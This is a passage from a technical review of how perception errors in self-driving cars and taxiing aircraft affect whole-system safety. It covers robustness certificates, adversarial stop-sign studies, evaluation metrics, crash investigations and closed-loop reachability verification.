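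A stable miss is worse than a stable overestimate, because if the detector never reports the van, the car hits it at the full 20 m/s.

### An erratic detector in a car that stops

Suppose instead that the detector misses the van in 60% of frames, and that changing the pixels by a single brightness level is often enough to turn a detection into a miss. Few of its detections would earn a certificate. But the tracker needs only two detections, in any of the 25 frames between 100 m and 50 m, to confirm the van and start braking. If the misses are independent, the chance of getting no detection or only one is

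$$0.6^{25}+25\times0.4\times0.6^{24}\approx0.00005.$$

The car fails to stop about 5 times in 100,000. If something guaranteed at least two detections in those 25 frames, the car would stop every time, even if the detector missed the van in the other 23.

*Failing to Learn* (2017) reports that neural detectors often lose an object from one frame to the next even when little has moved. It uses a tracker to work out where the missing object should be.

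The low failure rate depends on the misses being independent. Suppose 60% of vans are dark, and the detector recognizes every light van but no dark ones. It still misses 60% of frames on average, but the car now crashes on 60% of its approaches, about 12,000 times as often as it would if the misses were independent.

Real errors usually fall in between. *PEM* (2023), a paper on modelling perception errors, lists influences such as an object's distance, size, colour and material, and whether something hides it. Several of these hardly change during the 2.5 seconds the car takes to capture 25 frames. Suppose the misses come in runs that last one second on average. The detector has a 10% chance of detecting the object in the frame after a miss, and a 15% chance of missing it in the frame after a detection. It still misses 60% of frames overall, but the chance of fewer than two detections rises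 to about 8%.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of model to make the Apollo driving software lose sight of a vehicle it was following in a simulator. Detecting the vehicle more than about 75% of the time did not prevent more collisions. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect.

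Fragility does matter if someone is attacking the car. An attacker who can suppress a detection with a small change may be able to do so in every frame, so all the misses would have the same cause.

A robustness certificate does not show whether the output is correct or whether the certificate covers the images the vehicle encounters on the road. It also does not account for how long errors last, when the output arrives, how the vehicle's motion changes the next image, or what tracking, fusion and planning do with the result.

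### How errors pass from one part to the next

Each interface in the stack can shrink, pass on or enlarge an error. For example, Autoware drops detections that score below a threshold, so a tiny decrease in a van's score can remove the van from the list of detected objects.

A tracker bridges short gaps, but it can also enlarge small errors when it calculates speed from changes in position. Suppose every distance estimate is within half a metre of the truth. Two estimates taken 0.1 s apart may be wrong by half a metre in opposite directions, making the calculated speed wrong by 1 m / 0.1 s = 10 m/s. Comparing positions a full second apart reduces this error to 1 m/s, but the tracker then takes longer to detect that a vehicle ahead is braking.

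The tracker can also fail when the detector is perfect. Piazzoni and colleagues simulated a pedestrian crossing the road. The software detected the pedestrian in every frame but often treated them as a new object, with no history from which to calculate a velocity. As the chance of losing the track approached 50%, the software could no longer predict the pedestrian's path and did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this failure to a 2018 accident in which an experimental self-driving car killed a pedestrian.

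Fusion, which combines several sensors, works best when their errors are independent. Suppose that a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss the van on a share $p$ of approaches, and that $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. Both miss it on a share

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p=1\%$ and no correlation, that is one approach in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.6, it is about 60 in 10,000.

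If the channels' errors were independent, testing would also require far less data, because engineers could test each channel separately against a much looser target. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculate that in their most favourable case, two independent channels would need about 28,700 times less test data than a single system. But when they trained networks on standard sets of small images, the correlation between errors was close to 0.60 even for the most diverse networks. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, lowered the correlation, but not enough to achieve the calculated reduction in test data.

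Real sensors may differ more than those toy ones. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths. In fog, a camera may miss an object while lidar detects one that isn't there. This argument about sensor physics is reasonable, but some faults have other causes. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to software that freezes or delays frames before fusion, and to calibration errors that shift positions while every sensor seems healthy. If the software's value for the camera's direction is off by 3 degrees, a van 60 m away appears about 3 m to one side. That is most of a lane's width, so the planner may treat the road as clear.

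A planner can sometimes cancel an error completely. The network that overestimated distances by 20% caused a crash because the planner compared its estimate with a fixed 55 m. Suppose the planner instead divides the estimated distance by the closing speed and brakes when the result falls to 2.75 s. If the tracker calculates the closing speed from the same distance estimates, that speed is also 20% too high. At a true distance of 55 m, the planner divides 66 m by 24 m/s and gets 2.75 s, so the car stops 5 m short of the van. If the planner takes the speed from the wheels instead, it divides by the correct 20 m/s and brakes too late, and the car crashes as before.

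Even a perfect estimate is dangerous if it arrives late. If the car brakes at a correctly estimated 55 m but processing takes an extra half second, it travels another 10 m before the brakes act and hits the van at about 7 m/s, slightly faster than in the crash caused by the 20% error. Pavlitska and colleagues list delayed perception as a separate hazard from lack of robustness. A standard robustness proof can't cover delay because it treats the network as a mathematical function, which has no running time.

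The vehicle's motion then changes what the camera sees next, which can limit an error or make it grow. Suppose that at each step, an aircraft on a taxiway corrects a tenth of its estimated distance from the centreline. If the estimate is always 1 m too far to the right, the aircraft settles 1 m to the left of the line, where the estimate is zero. Now suppose instead that the network is accurate near the centreline, but that from 4 m outwards, where it had few training images, it places the aircraft on the wrong side of the line, at a fifth of the true distance. If a gust pushes the aircraft out to 4 m, each correction moves it 2% farther out, and after about 35 steps it reaches 8 m, the limit that Păsăreanu and colleagues used for TaxiNet. Photographs from well-steered runs would not include these views, so a certificate based on such photographs would not cover them.

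### What would a sufficient guarantee look like?

A strong enough guarantee about perception would imply that the vehicle is safe, but it would have to be a different kind of guarantee from a robustness certificate. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* writes the network's output as the true quantity plus an error, $y_k=g(s_k)+v_k$, and notes that reasoning about safety then requires only a bound on $v_k$.

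A perception contract supplies that bound. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it as a map $M$ that gives a set of permitted estimates for each true state and meets two conditions. The actual estimate must be in the permitted set, so $N(p(s,e))\in M(s)$ for every state and condition that the contract covers. The vehicle must also stay safe whichever permitted estimates it receives. For the car that brakes at an estimated 55 m, the permitted estimates could be up to 10% too high, since the car would still brake at a true distance of at least 55 / 1.1 = 50 m.

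A robustness certificate limits how much the error $v$ can change when the pixels change, but not how large $v$ is. In the first crash, the error was about 9 m when the car started to brake, and no small change to the pixels would have altered it. A larger radius, a smaller tolerance or a proof that covered every possible image would not have helped. *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines global robustness, which requires any two similar inputs in a whole region to give similar outputs. That would solve the problem of coverage, but a network that outputs 80 m for every image, whatever the true distance, is globally robust.

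Labels can supply some of what is missing. If the true distance in a photograph $x$ is $d$, then

$$|N(x')-d|\;\le\;|N(x')-N(x)|+|N(x)-d|.$$

The certificate limits how much the output can change, and the label shows how wrong the output was on the labelled image. Together they limit the error on every neighbouring image that shows the van at the same distance. This would amount to a contract if every image the camera might record were close enough to a labelled one. But even a tiny turn of the camera can take an image outside the certified set, so nobody could label enough images.

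Wang, Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the network is exactly right on every undisturbed image. They calculate how far a disturbance can move the estimate, and which states the vehicle could reach as a result. They say the method would also work with a known limit on the network's ordinary error, but that such a limit is very hard to find.

A network verifier alone can't prove a perception contract, because the contract compares the network's output with the true state, which is not one of the network's inputs. Mitra and colleagues describe a 2018 proposal to use Reluplex to prove properties of a perception network over whole regions of its input space. Properties proved this way would certainly hold, but they might not be enough to make the system safe.

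*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of guarantees for systems that combine software and physical machinery, found that publications rarely state what they require of perception, even when the guarantee depends on it. Unless control engineers state that requirement, a perception team doesn't know what it has to prove.

### Should engineers aim for perfect components?

Xu, Ganguli and colleagues argue in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that engineers should accept imperfect components and calculate how much imperfection the whole system can tolerate. Much of their work concerns control software that sometimes misses its deadlines. They require at least $m$ of every $k$ consecutive runs to finish on time, and check how far the vehicle could then stray from its ideal path. The tracker's requirement has a similar form, with $m=2$ and $k=25$.

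*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) similarly argues that a sensing failure, such as missing an object in one of 60 frames, matters only if it could lead to a safety incident.

Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, describe a way to find the perception errors that affect safety. They analysed an emergency braking system that must keep at least 2 m from any obstacle, first assuming that its image classifier was always right and then that it was always wrong. Applied to the car and the van, this method would rule out many situations. A van parked in another street is harmless even if the detector always fails. A car that comes round a bend at 20 m/s with the van 30 m ahead will crash even with perfect perception, because it needs 50 m to stop. The search for errors can focus on the remaining situations, where perception decides the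 outcome. In their tests, one misclassified image showed a vehicle too far away to be a hazard, while another showed one close enough for the error to violate the 2 m requirement.

The same kind of perception error can have opposite effects on safety depending on the situation. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated a self-driving car at a junction and corrupted its perception of the crossing traffic. Errors about the first crossing car raised the odds of a collision about sixfold, while errors about the third lowered them. An average detection score would count these errors equally.

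The argument for tolerating imperfection is convincing, but it applies more easily to deadlines than to perception. A scheduler can ensure that enough runs finish on time, but nothing can make a detector recognize a dark van in two of 25 frames. A carmaker that relies on those two detections therefore needs evidence from whole approaches, including those to dark vans, in fog and with a low sun. The single-frame miss rate is not enough, because it is 60% both for the car that almost always stops and for the one that usually crashes.

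## How far do component results and system results differ in practice?

In one study, two detectors had almost the same miss rate but opposite effects on the simulated car. One missed an altered stop sign 71% of the time, yet the car obeyed the sign in every run. The other missed its sign 70% of the time, and at 30 mph the car drove past the stop line in every run.

Few studies measure both component and system results. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, started from 1,125 candidate papers and ended with 21 that judged an attack by whether the whole vehicle failed.

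### Stop signs that the detector missed and the car obeyed

The stop-sign results come from Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They tested three published attacks, each a printed pattern meant to hide a stop sign, on three versions of the YOLO detector and on the slower Faster R-CNN. They filmed the altered signs beside a real road, from 45 m down to 4 m, and recorded how often each detector missed the sign at each distance. Averaged over all distances, the miss rates ranged from 5% to 71%.

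They then had a simulated car approach a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), and randomly deleted its detections at the measured rates. The rest of the stack was a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and ordinary controllers. In ten runs for each attack and speed, the car never passed the stop line.

The average miss rate weights all distances equally, whether or not they matter for braking. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 m to stop. Under one of the attacks, YOLOv3 missed the sign in most frames beyond 20 m but detected it in 90% of frames between 20 m and 15 m, so the tracker registered the sign before the car had to brake.

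The attack also accounts for only about five percentage points of the 71% figure. YOLOv2, the detector that produced it, missed the clean sign 66% of the time averaged over the same distances, and never detected a clean sign from more than 20 m away. A car needs about 20 m to stop from 35 mph, so it is hard to see how one with this detector could stop in time. The paper reports that it always did, but omits 35 mph from a later comparison limited to cases where the car obeyed clean signs.

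For that comparison, Wang, Luo and colleagues designed new attacks that took the car's braking distance and tracker into account. Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average:

| Detector | Missed, published attack | Runs past the line | Missed, system-aware attack | Runs past the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71% | 0% at 25 mph | 88% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3 | 53% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph | 70% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
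| YOLOv5 | 41% | 0% at 25, 30 and 35 mph | 62% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The 10% came from another variant of the attack, whose miss rate is not in the table. The new attack on YOLOv5 had a lower miss rate than the published attack on YOLOv2, but it made the car run the sign every time at 35 mph. The tracker had protected the car from the published attacks only because they were weak at the distances that mattered.

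Even a published attack succeeded when the car braked more gently. At 35 mph, braking at 6 m/s² takes about 20 m and braking at 3.4 m/s² takes about 36 m. A car that brakes gently therefore has to detect the stop sign from farther away, where YOLOv5 missed it in nearly every frame. The car drove past the sign in up to half of its runs with gentle braking, depending on the tracker's settings, and in none with hard braking. The reassuring result for stop signs also does not extend to people. A published pattern printed on a T-shirt led to collisions with the pedestrian wearing it in 47% of runs on average.

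The simulation was probably easier for the car than real driving, because it deleted each detection independently, whereas real misses tend to come one after another. Ten runs are also too few to establish that violations are rare. If the true rate were 25%, there would still be a 6% chance of seeing none. Wang, Luo and colleagues say the effect on real vehicles remains unclear.

### What cars on sale remember

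Some of the same researchers then tested four commercially available car models from best-selling US brands (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). The cars read stop signs, speed limits or both and display them to the driver. The researchers tried 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. In 28 combinations the car displayed the right sign every time. In the other two, both involving stop signs and the same car model, the attack worked every time. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 52% that their inventors had reported for transferring them to other networks.

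The researchers suspected that the cars kept signs in memory, so they parked each one, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign in every trial. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

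This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to plant a false one. Divide the approach into $m$ intervals, each long enough for the car to memorize what it detects, and let $q_i$ be the chance that the attack succeeds in interval $i$. If the intervals are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are

$$\text{hiding a sign: } \prod_{i=1}^{m} q_i,\qquad \text{planting a false one: } 1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-q_i).$$

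Because the car remembers a sign after detecting it once, an attack that hides a sign has to work in every interval, while an attack that plants one has to work only once. With five intervals and a 50% chance in each, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and planting succeeds 97% of the time.

Wang, Xie and colleagues used these formulas to rescore published attacks on academic detectors. One hiding attack's average success rate fell from 57% to 7%, and another's fell from 87% to 45%. The paper that proposed the second hiding attack also proposed a false-sign attack, which had looked about a third as effective as the hiding attack by the usual measure. With memory taken into account, the false-sign attack scored 88%, nearly twice as high as the hiding attack. A car that remembers signs therefore tolerates missed detections well, but a single false detection can have a lasting effect.

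Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed, however. The car that didn't retain detected signs resisted every attack, and the car that was fooled twice was one that did. The attacks may not have transferred to the cars' networks, which the researchers could not inspect. The formulas may also understate how strong hiding attacks are, because they treat the intervals as independent.

The test conditions were also easy for the cars. The researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in sunshine. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, but at 35 mph it takes only about 3 seconds and has far fewer chances to detect the sign. With three runs per combination, an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs about one time in eight. The tests measured what the dashboard displayed, not whether a car braked.

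### Do scores on recorded drives predict how a car drives?

Component and system results can also differ when nobody is attacking the car. Developers usually test a driving network in an open loop, running it on recorded drives and comparing its output with what the original driver did. In a closed-loop test, the network controls the car, usually in a simulator.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer from camera images and measured both their steering error and the share of trips they completed. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between average squared steering error and trip completion had a magnitude of only 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Two networks had similar errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one,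 typically because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way. Such mistakes are brief, so they hardly affect an error averaged over hours of driving.

The recordings were part of the problem, because they rarely showed the road as it looks to a car that has drifted. When Codevilla and colleagues added images from cameras facing to either side, the correlation rose to 0.77. Guan and colleagues list other causes of disagreement. Open-loop scores often penalize a safe manoeuvre for differing from the recorded one, and recorded traffic can't react to what the network does.

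Later comparisons have produced mixed results. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the experiment with 82 models in harder simulated traffic. Two error measures had correlations of about 0.65 with online performance in 2018, but only 0.22 and 0.56 here. The online measure had also changed, from completed trips to a driving score that multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. The paper's proposed error measure, which gives more weight to moments when the network is uncertain, reached 0.69. Many of the 82 models were variants of one another with random parts switched off, so they provide less evidence than 82 independent models would. The real-world tests used only small remote-controlled vehicles.

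*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for recent driving systems. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned and recorded paths was only weakly correlated with the driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the figures in its own table give −0.14, where −1 would mean that smaller distances always went with better driving. A newer open-loop score called NAVSIM, which checks each planned path for collisions, for leaving the road and for progress, was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score across eight systems.

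The exceptions show that the driving score measures more than safety. SafeDrive had the best open-loop results of the eight systems for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but ranked fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. The open-loop collision measure had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with the driving score, but this doesn't show that it predicts collisions poorly, because the driving score also rewards progress. Scores can also vary by about five points between runs of the same system, which is enough to change the order of some of the eight.

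These studies all tested systems that produce a driving plan or steering command, so they don't isolate perception. Schreier, Renz and colleagues isolated it in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) and found a much closer relationship between component and system results. They tested 16 lidar detectors in the same simulated car, with the same tracker and planner. Average precision, the standard measure of detection quality, had a correlation of 0.81 with the driving score and 0.90 with the number of collisions. When they gave nearby objects more weight, the correlation with collisions rose to 0.96.

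This is good evidence that a better detector usually makes a given car drive better. But Schreier and colleagues calculated the detection scores from the same drives on which they counted collisions, which removes the mismatch between recorded and actual driving that affected Codevilla and colleagues' results. Half of the detectors were also partly trained versions of the other half, which widened the range of quality and made a strong correlation easier to find. A correlation only ranks detectors, so the best of the 16 could still be unsafe. The same detector could also perform differently with another planner.

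### Scoring a detection error by its effect on the plan

Average precision treats a missed van directly ahead much like a missed car parked far behind. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, instead measure how much an error changes the plan. They train a neural planner that outputs a probability for each place the car might be at each moment in the next few seconds. They run it once with the true objects, which gives probabilities $P$, and once with the detected objects, which gives $Q$. Their measure, called PKL, adds up the following quantity over those moments:

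$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $x$ runs over the possible places. If the detector makes no errors, $P$ and $Q$ are identical and the result is zero.

Suppose the planner gives a 90% chance that, at a given moment, the car will have stopped short of the broken-down van and a 10% chance that it will have driven on. If the detector misses the van, those chances become 5% and 95%, and that moment contributes 0.9 log(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.95), or about 2.4. If the detector misses only the parked car behind, the chances stay the same and the contribution is zero.

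Philion and colleagues showed people scenes in which PKL and standard measures ranked the severity of errors differently, and people agreed with PKL 79% of the time. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) applied PKL to every entry in a public detection contest and found that it correlated only somewhat with average precision. Neither result shows which measure better predicts crashes. PKL also depends on the planner it uses, so if that planner ignores cyclists, PKL doesn't penalize a detector for missing one.

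Schreier and colleagues compared planner-centred measures with closed-loop driving, but their measures were simpler than PKL and based on how far the planned path moves. These measures had correlations of 0.70 and 0.78 with the driving score, slightly lower than average precision's. The difference may be due to chance, since with 16 detectors a measured correlation of 0.85 is compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.95. But there is so far no evidence from closed-loop driving that planner-centred measures are better than average precision.

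### Crashes in which the car had detected the obstacle

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's behaviour in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was about 110 m away and travelling at about 44 mph. With the delay and braking assumed for the car approaching the van, it would have needed about 49 m to stop.

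The software kept switching its classification of her between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Those positions showed her crossing the road, but the software often treated her as stationary or as moving along a neighbouring lane. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from crossings, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

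The software detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid sudden braking for false alarms, and this delay used up most of the remaining time. The Board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

More stable classification would have helped, but successive views of a person crossing a road differ by far more than a robustness proof covers. A simpler fix at the interface would have been to keep an object's past positions whenever its label changed. A detection score would have been higher because the system found the pedestrian early and lower because of the wrong labels, but it would not have shown that a change of label also erased her past positions.

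Two recalls that Waymo reported to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, also involved errors after detection. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes, and the software that both cars ran mispredicted the pickup's motion. In May 2024, another Waymo car drove into a telephone pole in a Phoenix alley. The software had given the pole a low damage score, meaning a low estimate of the harm from hitting it, and the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface.

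Incident reports give details that simulators may miss, but they can't show how common perception errors are, because nobody investigates when a car loses an object's tracking history and then passes the object safely.

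## Can the whole loop from camera to motion be verified?

Researchers have proved that an aircraft stays on its runway and that a car stops in time, in both cases with a neural network processing the camera images. Each proof covers every drive that its mathematical model allows, but that model replaces the real camera and scene. The images are also tiny, at 32 by 32 pixels in the first proofs to include a transformer network.

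### Computing every state the vehicle could reach

Reachability analysis starts from the set of states in which the vehicle may begin. It computes every state the vehicle could be in one step later, then two steps later, and so on. With starting states $S_0$ and conditions $E$, as in the safety claim, the sets are

$$R_0=S_0,\qquad R_{k+1}=\{\,f(s,h(N(p(s,e)))) : s\in R_k,\ e\in E\,\}.$$

The vehicle is safe as long as every $R_k$ lies inside the set of safe states $C$. If a step adds no states beyond those in the earlier sets, later steps can't add any either, so a finite calculation can prove safety for all time.

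Tools can rarely compute these sets exactly, so, like network verifiers, they compute larger sets with simpler shapes. In a loop, the excess feeds into the next step. For example, suppose an aircraft starts within 1 m of the centreline and corrects a tenth of its distance from the line at each step. After one step it is within 0.9 m. An interval calculation that ignores the link between position and correction adds a position of up to 1 m to a correction of up to 0.1 m, and gets 1.1 m. The true range shrinks by 10% at every step while the computed range grows by 10%. After 22 steps the aircraft is within 10 cm of the line, but the proof fails because the computed range has passed 8 m, the limit that Păsăreanu and colleagues used for TaxiNet.

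Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, call this one-step error and distinguish it from multi-step error, which comes from rounding. Many methods divide the possible states into a grid of cells and, after each step, replace the computed set with all the cells it touches, so a set that extends a millimetre into a cell grows to include the whole cell.

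### What closed-loop tools handle without a camera

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual competition for tools that verify neural controllers in a closed loop. Four tools competed on 12 benchmarks, none of which takes images as input. The controllers receive the vehicle's state directly, as if perception were perfect. They have at most 12 inputs, a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

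One benchmark resembles the car and the van. A car travels at 30 m/s, between 79 and 100 m behind another car that suddenly slows down. The tools had to prove that for 5 seconds the gap stays above 10 m plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved this, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

Harder benchmarks show how the excess builds up. In one, a controller balances a pole on a cart by making 50 decisions a second for 10 seconds. Only the tool CORA proved that this works, and only after cutting the range of each starting variable to 40%. In another, no tool proved that a docking spacecraft keeps to its speed limit for 40 seconds across the full range of starting speeds, though the tool JuliaReach proved it for half that range. Simulations looked stable, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit.

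Training can also make this verification faster. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinarily trained controller that steers a robot around an obstacle, and 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of states instead of single states. Overall, the four tools settled almost the same problems as in 2025.

### A network in place of the camera

To put a camera in the loop, a verifier needs a formula for the camera $p$. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used a neural network as that formula. (This is Sydney Katz of Stanford, not the Katz of Reluplex.) They trained this network, the generator, on 10,000 flight-simulator images, all from one 200 m stretch of runway. It takes the aircraft's position and heading and produces a matching image. A second network learned to distinguish generated images from simulator images,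 and its output guided the generator's training. The generator also takes two latent variables, which are inputs for image details that position and heading don't determine, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

The generator's output is the controller's input, so the two form a single network with only four inputs, and the pixels become hidden values inside it. A verifier can then bound the steering angle for a whole cell of positions and headings. Results on the verification competition's distance-estimating networks showed that a single query about such a network is often manageable, even when the network is large, but a closed-loop proof requires a query for every cell.

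The taxiing network was much smaller. Katz and Corso's team reduced each camera image to 16 by 8 grey pixels and replaced their first generator with a simpler one that imitates it. They divided the states into 16,384 cells, each covering 17 cm of position and about half a degree of heading. They proved that an aircraft anywhere on the 20 m wide runway stays on it if its heading error is reasonably small. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a heading within 10 degrees of straight settles near the centre within 16 seconds. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards.

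The proof assumes that the speed is a constant 5 m/s, that the steering model is exact, and that the camera produces only images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues also limited the latent variables to 80% of their training range because the generator often produced faulty images near the ends of that range.

Cai and colleagues tightened the computed sets in two ways. First, they kept the link between the aircraft's state and its steering by using star sets, which record how outputs depend on inputs. Adding the equations of motion to the network as an extra layer failed because α,β-CROWN's first bounds were so loose that the tangent function in those equations became infinite. Second, they used unrolling, which chained two copies of the generator, controller and equations of motion into one larger network, and they rounded to cells only after the second copy.

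From one test cell, the older method found 55 cells reachable after two steps. Keeping the link reduced this to 40, and unrolling reduced it to 25. When the analysis settled, the older method's set had 661 cells and the unrolled method's had 240, so the older set was 175% larger. (In this comparison the older method took 22 seconds of taxiing to settle, not the 16 that Katz and Corso's team had reported.)

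Both methods could answer the original question, so the unrolled method's smaller set made no difference there. It mattered when Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells to save computing time. The older method's set then spread beyond the runway after 3 seconds, and only the unrolled method proved the aircraft safe.

### Why a car that was barely moving could not be proved safe

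Cai and colleagues' second system is a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The generator produces a 32 by 32 image for each distance, and the controller uses the image and the car's speed to decide how hard to brake. The controller makes 20 decisions a second. The grid covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s with 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. When the analysis rounded after every decision, it could not prove any cell safe, even those where the stopped vehicle was almost 60 m away and the car was almost stationary.

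Rounding to whole cells explains why. At 0.3 m/s the car moves 1.5 cm per decision, a fortieth of a cell. But a car at the near edge of its cell crosses into the next one, and rounding adds all 60 cm of that cell to the computed set. The set can therefore advance one cell per decision, equivalent to 12 m/s. Braking at, say, 5 m/s² removes 0.25 m/s per decision, less than the range of speeds in one cell, so rounding restores the lost speed. After two decisions without rounding, the car has lost 0.5 m/s, and any car in the slowest row has stopped.

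Rounding less often should therefore help, whether the analysis unrolls more steps or the controller makes fewer decisions per second. The counts appear in the longer 2024 version of *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, in a table that swaps the labels for 5 and 20 decisions a second. Sorted by the time between roundings, they follow one pattern:

| Time between roundings | Steps unrolled and decisions per second | Cells proved safe |
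|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 1 at 20 | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 2 at 20, or 1 at 10 | 384 or 390 |
| 0.15 s | 3 at 20 | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 2 at 10, or 1 at 5 | 2,892 or 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 3 at 10 | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 2 at 5 | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 3 at 5 | 6,035 |

Simulations showed that about 3,500 cells were truly unsafe, so the last row leaves only 3.5% of cells unresolved. But the slowest controller, which is the easiest to verify, also had 4.4% more unsafe cells than the fastest, so choosing the controller with the most complete proof would mean choosing a slightly less safe one.

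Cai and colleagues conclude that the older method can't prove any state safe in this system. They infer this from the failure of their own one-step method, whose sets are smaller. The inference holds for 20 decisions a second. But the one-step method did prove some cells safe at 10 and 5 decisions a second, so the older method might have too.

The computing times, added up over all machines, were:

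| System | Image | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | 16 × 8, grey | 51 hours | 3,955 hours | not attempted |
| Braking, convolutional network | 32 × 32, grey | 125 hours | 169 hours | 374 hours |
| Braking, transformer | 32 × 32, colour | 2,631 hours | 3,113 hours | 3,609 hours |

Both systems have only two state variables. Adding a third, such as the speed of the vehicle ahead, would multiply the number of cells by 100 if the grid were equally fine, increasing the time from 125 hours to about 17 months.

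The braking proofs also cover very little variation in what the camera sees. The generator has four latent variables, each drawn from a standard normal distribution in training. The proofs cover only values between −0.01 and 0.01, and a random draw puts all four variables in that range about four times in a billion. In effect, the proofs cover one appearance of the obstacle at each distance, whereas the taxiing proof covers 64% of its generator's latent range. The obstacle is also hard to make out. If the camera has a 90-degree field of view, a van 2 m wide and 60 m away is about half a pixel across.

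### Building the scene instead of learning it

Geometry gives the exact image of a completely described scene, avoiding the errors a learned generator may make when drawing a runway. Mitra and colleagues describe two methods that use geometry in this way. One of them, NNLander-VeriF, models a pinhole camera looking at a runway during landing, rewrites the model as a neural network and connects it to the landing controller. A different runway requires a new camera model.

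The second method, by Habeeb, Prabhakar and others, builds a road scene from triangles. It divides the vehicle's possible positions into regions from which the camera records the same image, so one run of the network covers each region. The number of regions grows quickly. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an edge 1 m to the side of the camera's axis appears 20 pixels from the centre at 50 m and moves to the next pixel at 47.6 m. Between 60 m and 10 m it crosses 84 pixel boundaries, and every other edge in the scene adds its own crossings. Scenes with up to 800 triangle edges took about an hour. A later version, which stores a range for each pixel, handles much larger problems.

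Both methods can prove that the vehicle avoids danger in the described scene. They assume that the real scene contains nothing else and that the camera behaves like an ideal pinhole, with no noise, glare or change in the weather.

Real places are hard to describe in triangles, but software can reconstruct them from photographs as Gaussian splats, which are hundreds of thousands of soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. To draw a pixel, a program projects the blobs onto the image, calculates how strongly each one covers the pixel, and blends their colours from front to back. Li and colleagues compute bounds on the pixel's colour for a range of camera positions or directions. If any of several blobs might be in front, a simple bound adds up all their colours, and the pixel may come out white. Li and colleagues avoid sorting the blobs by bounding how much one hides the other in each pair.

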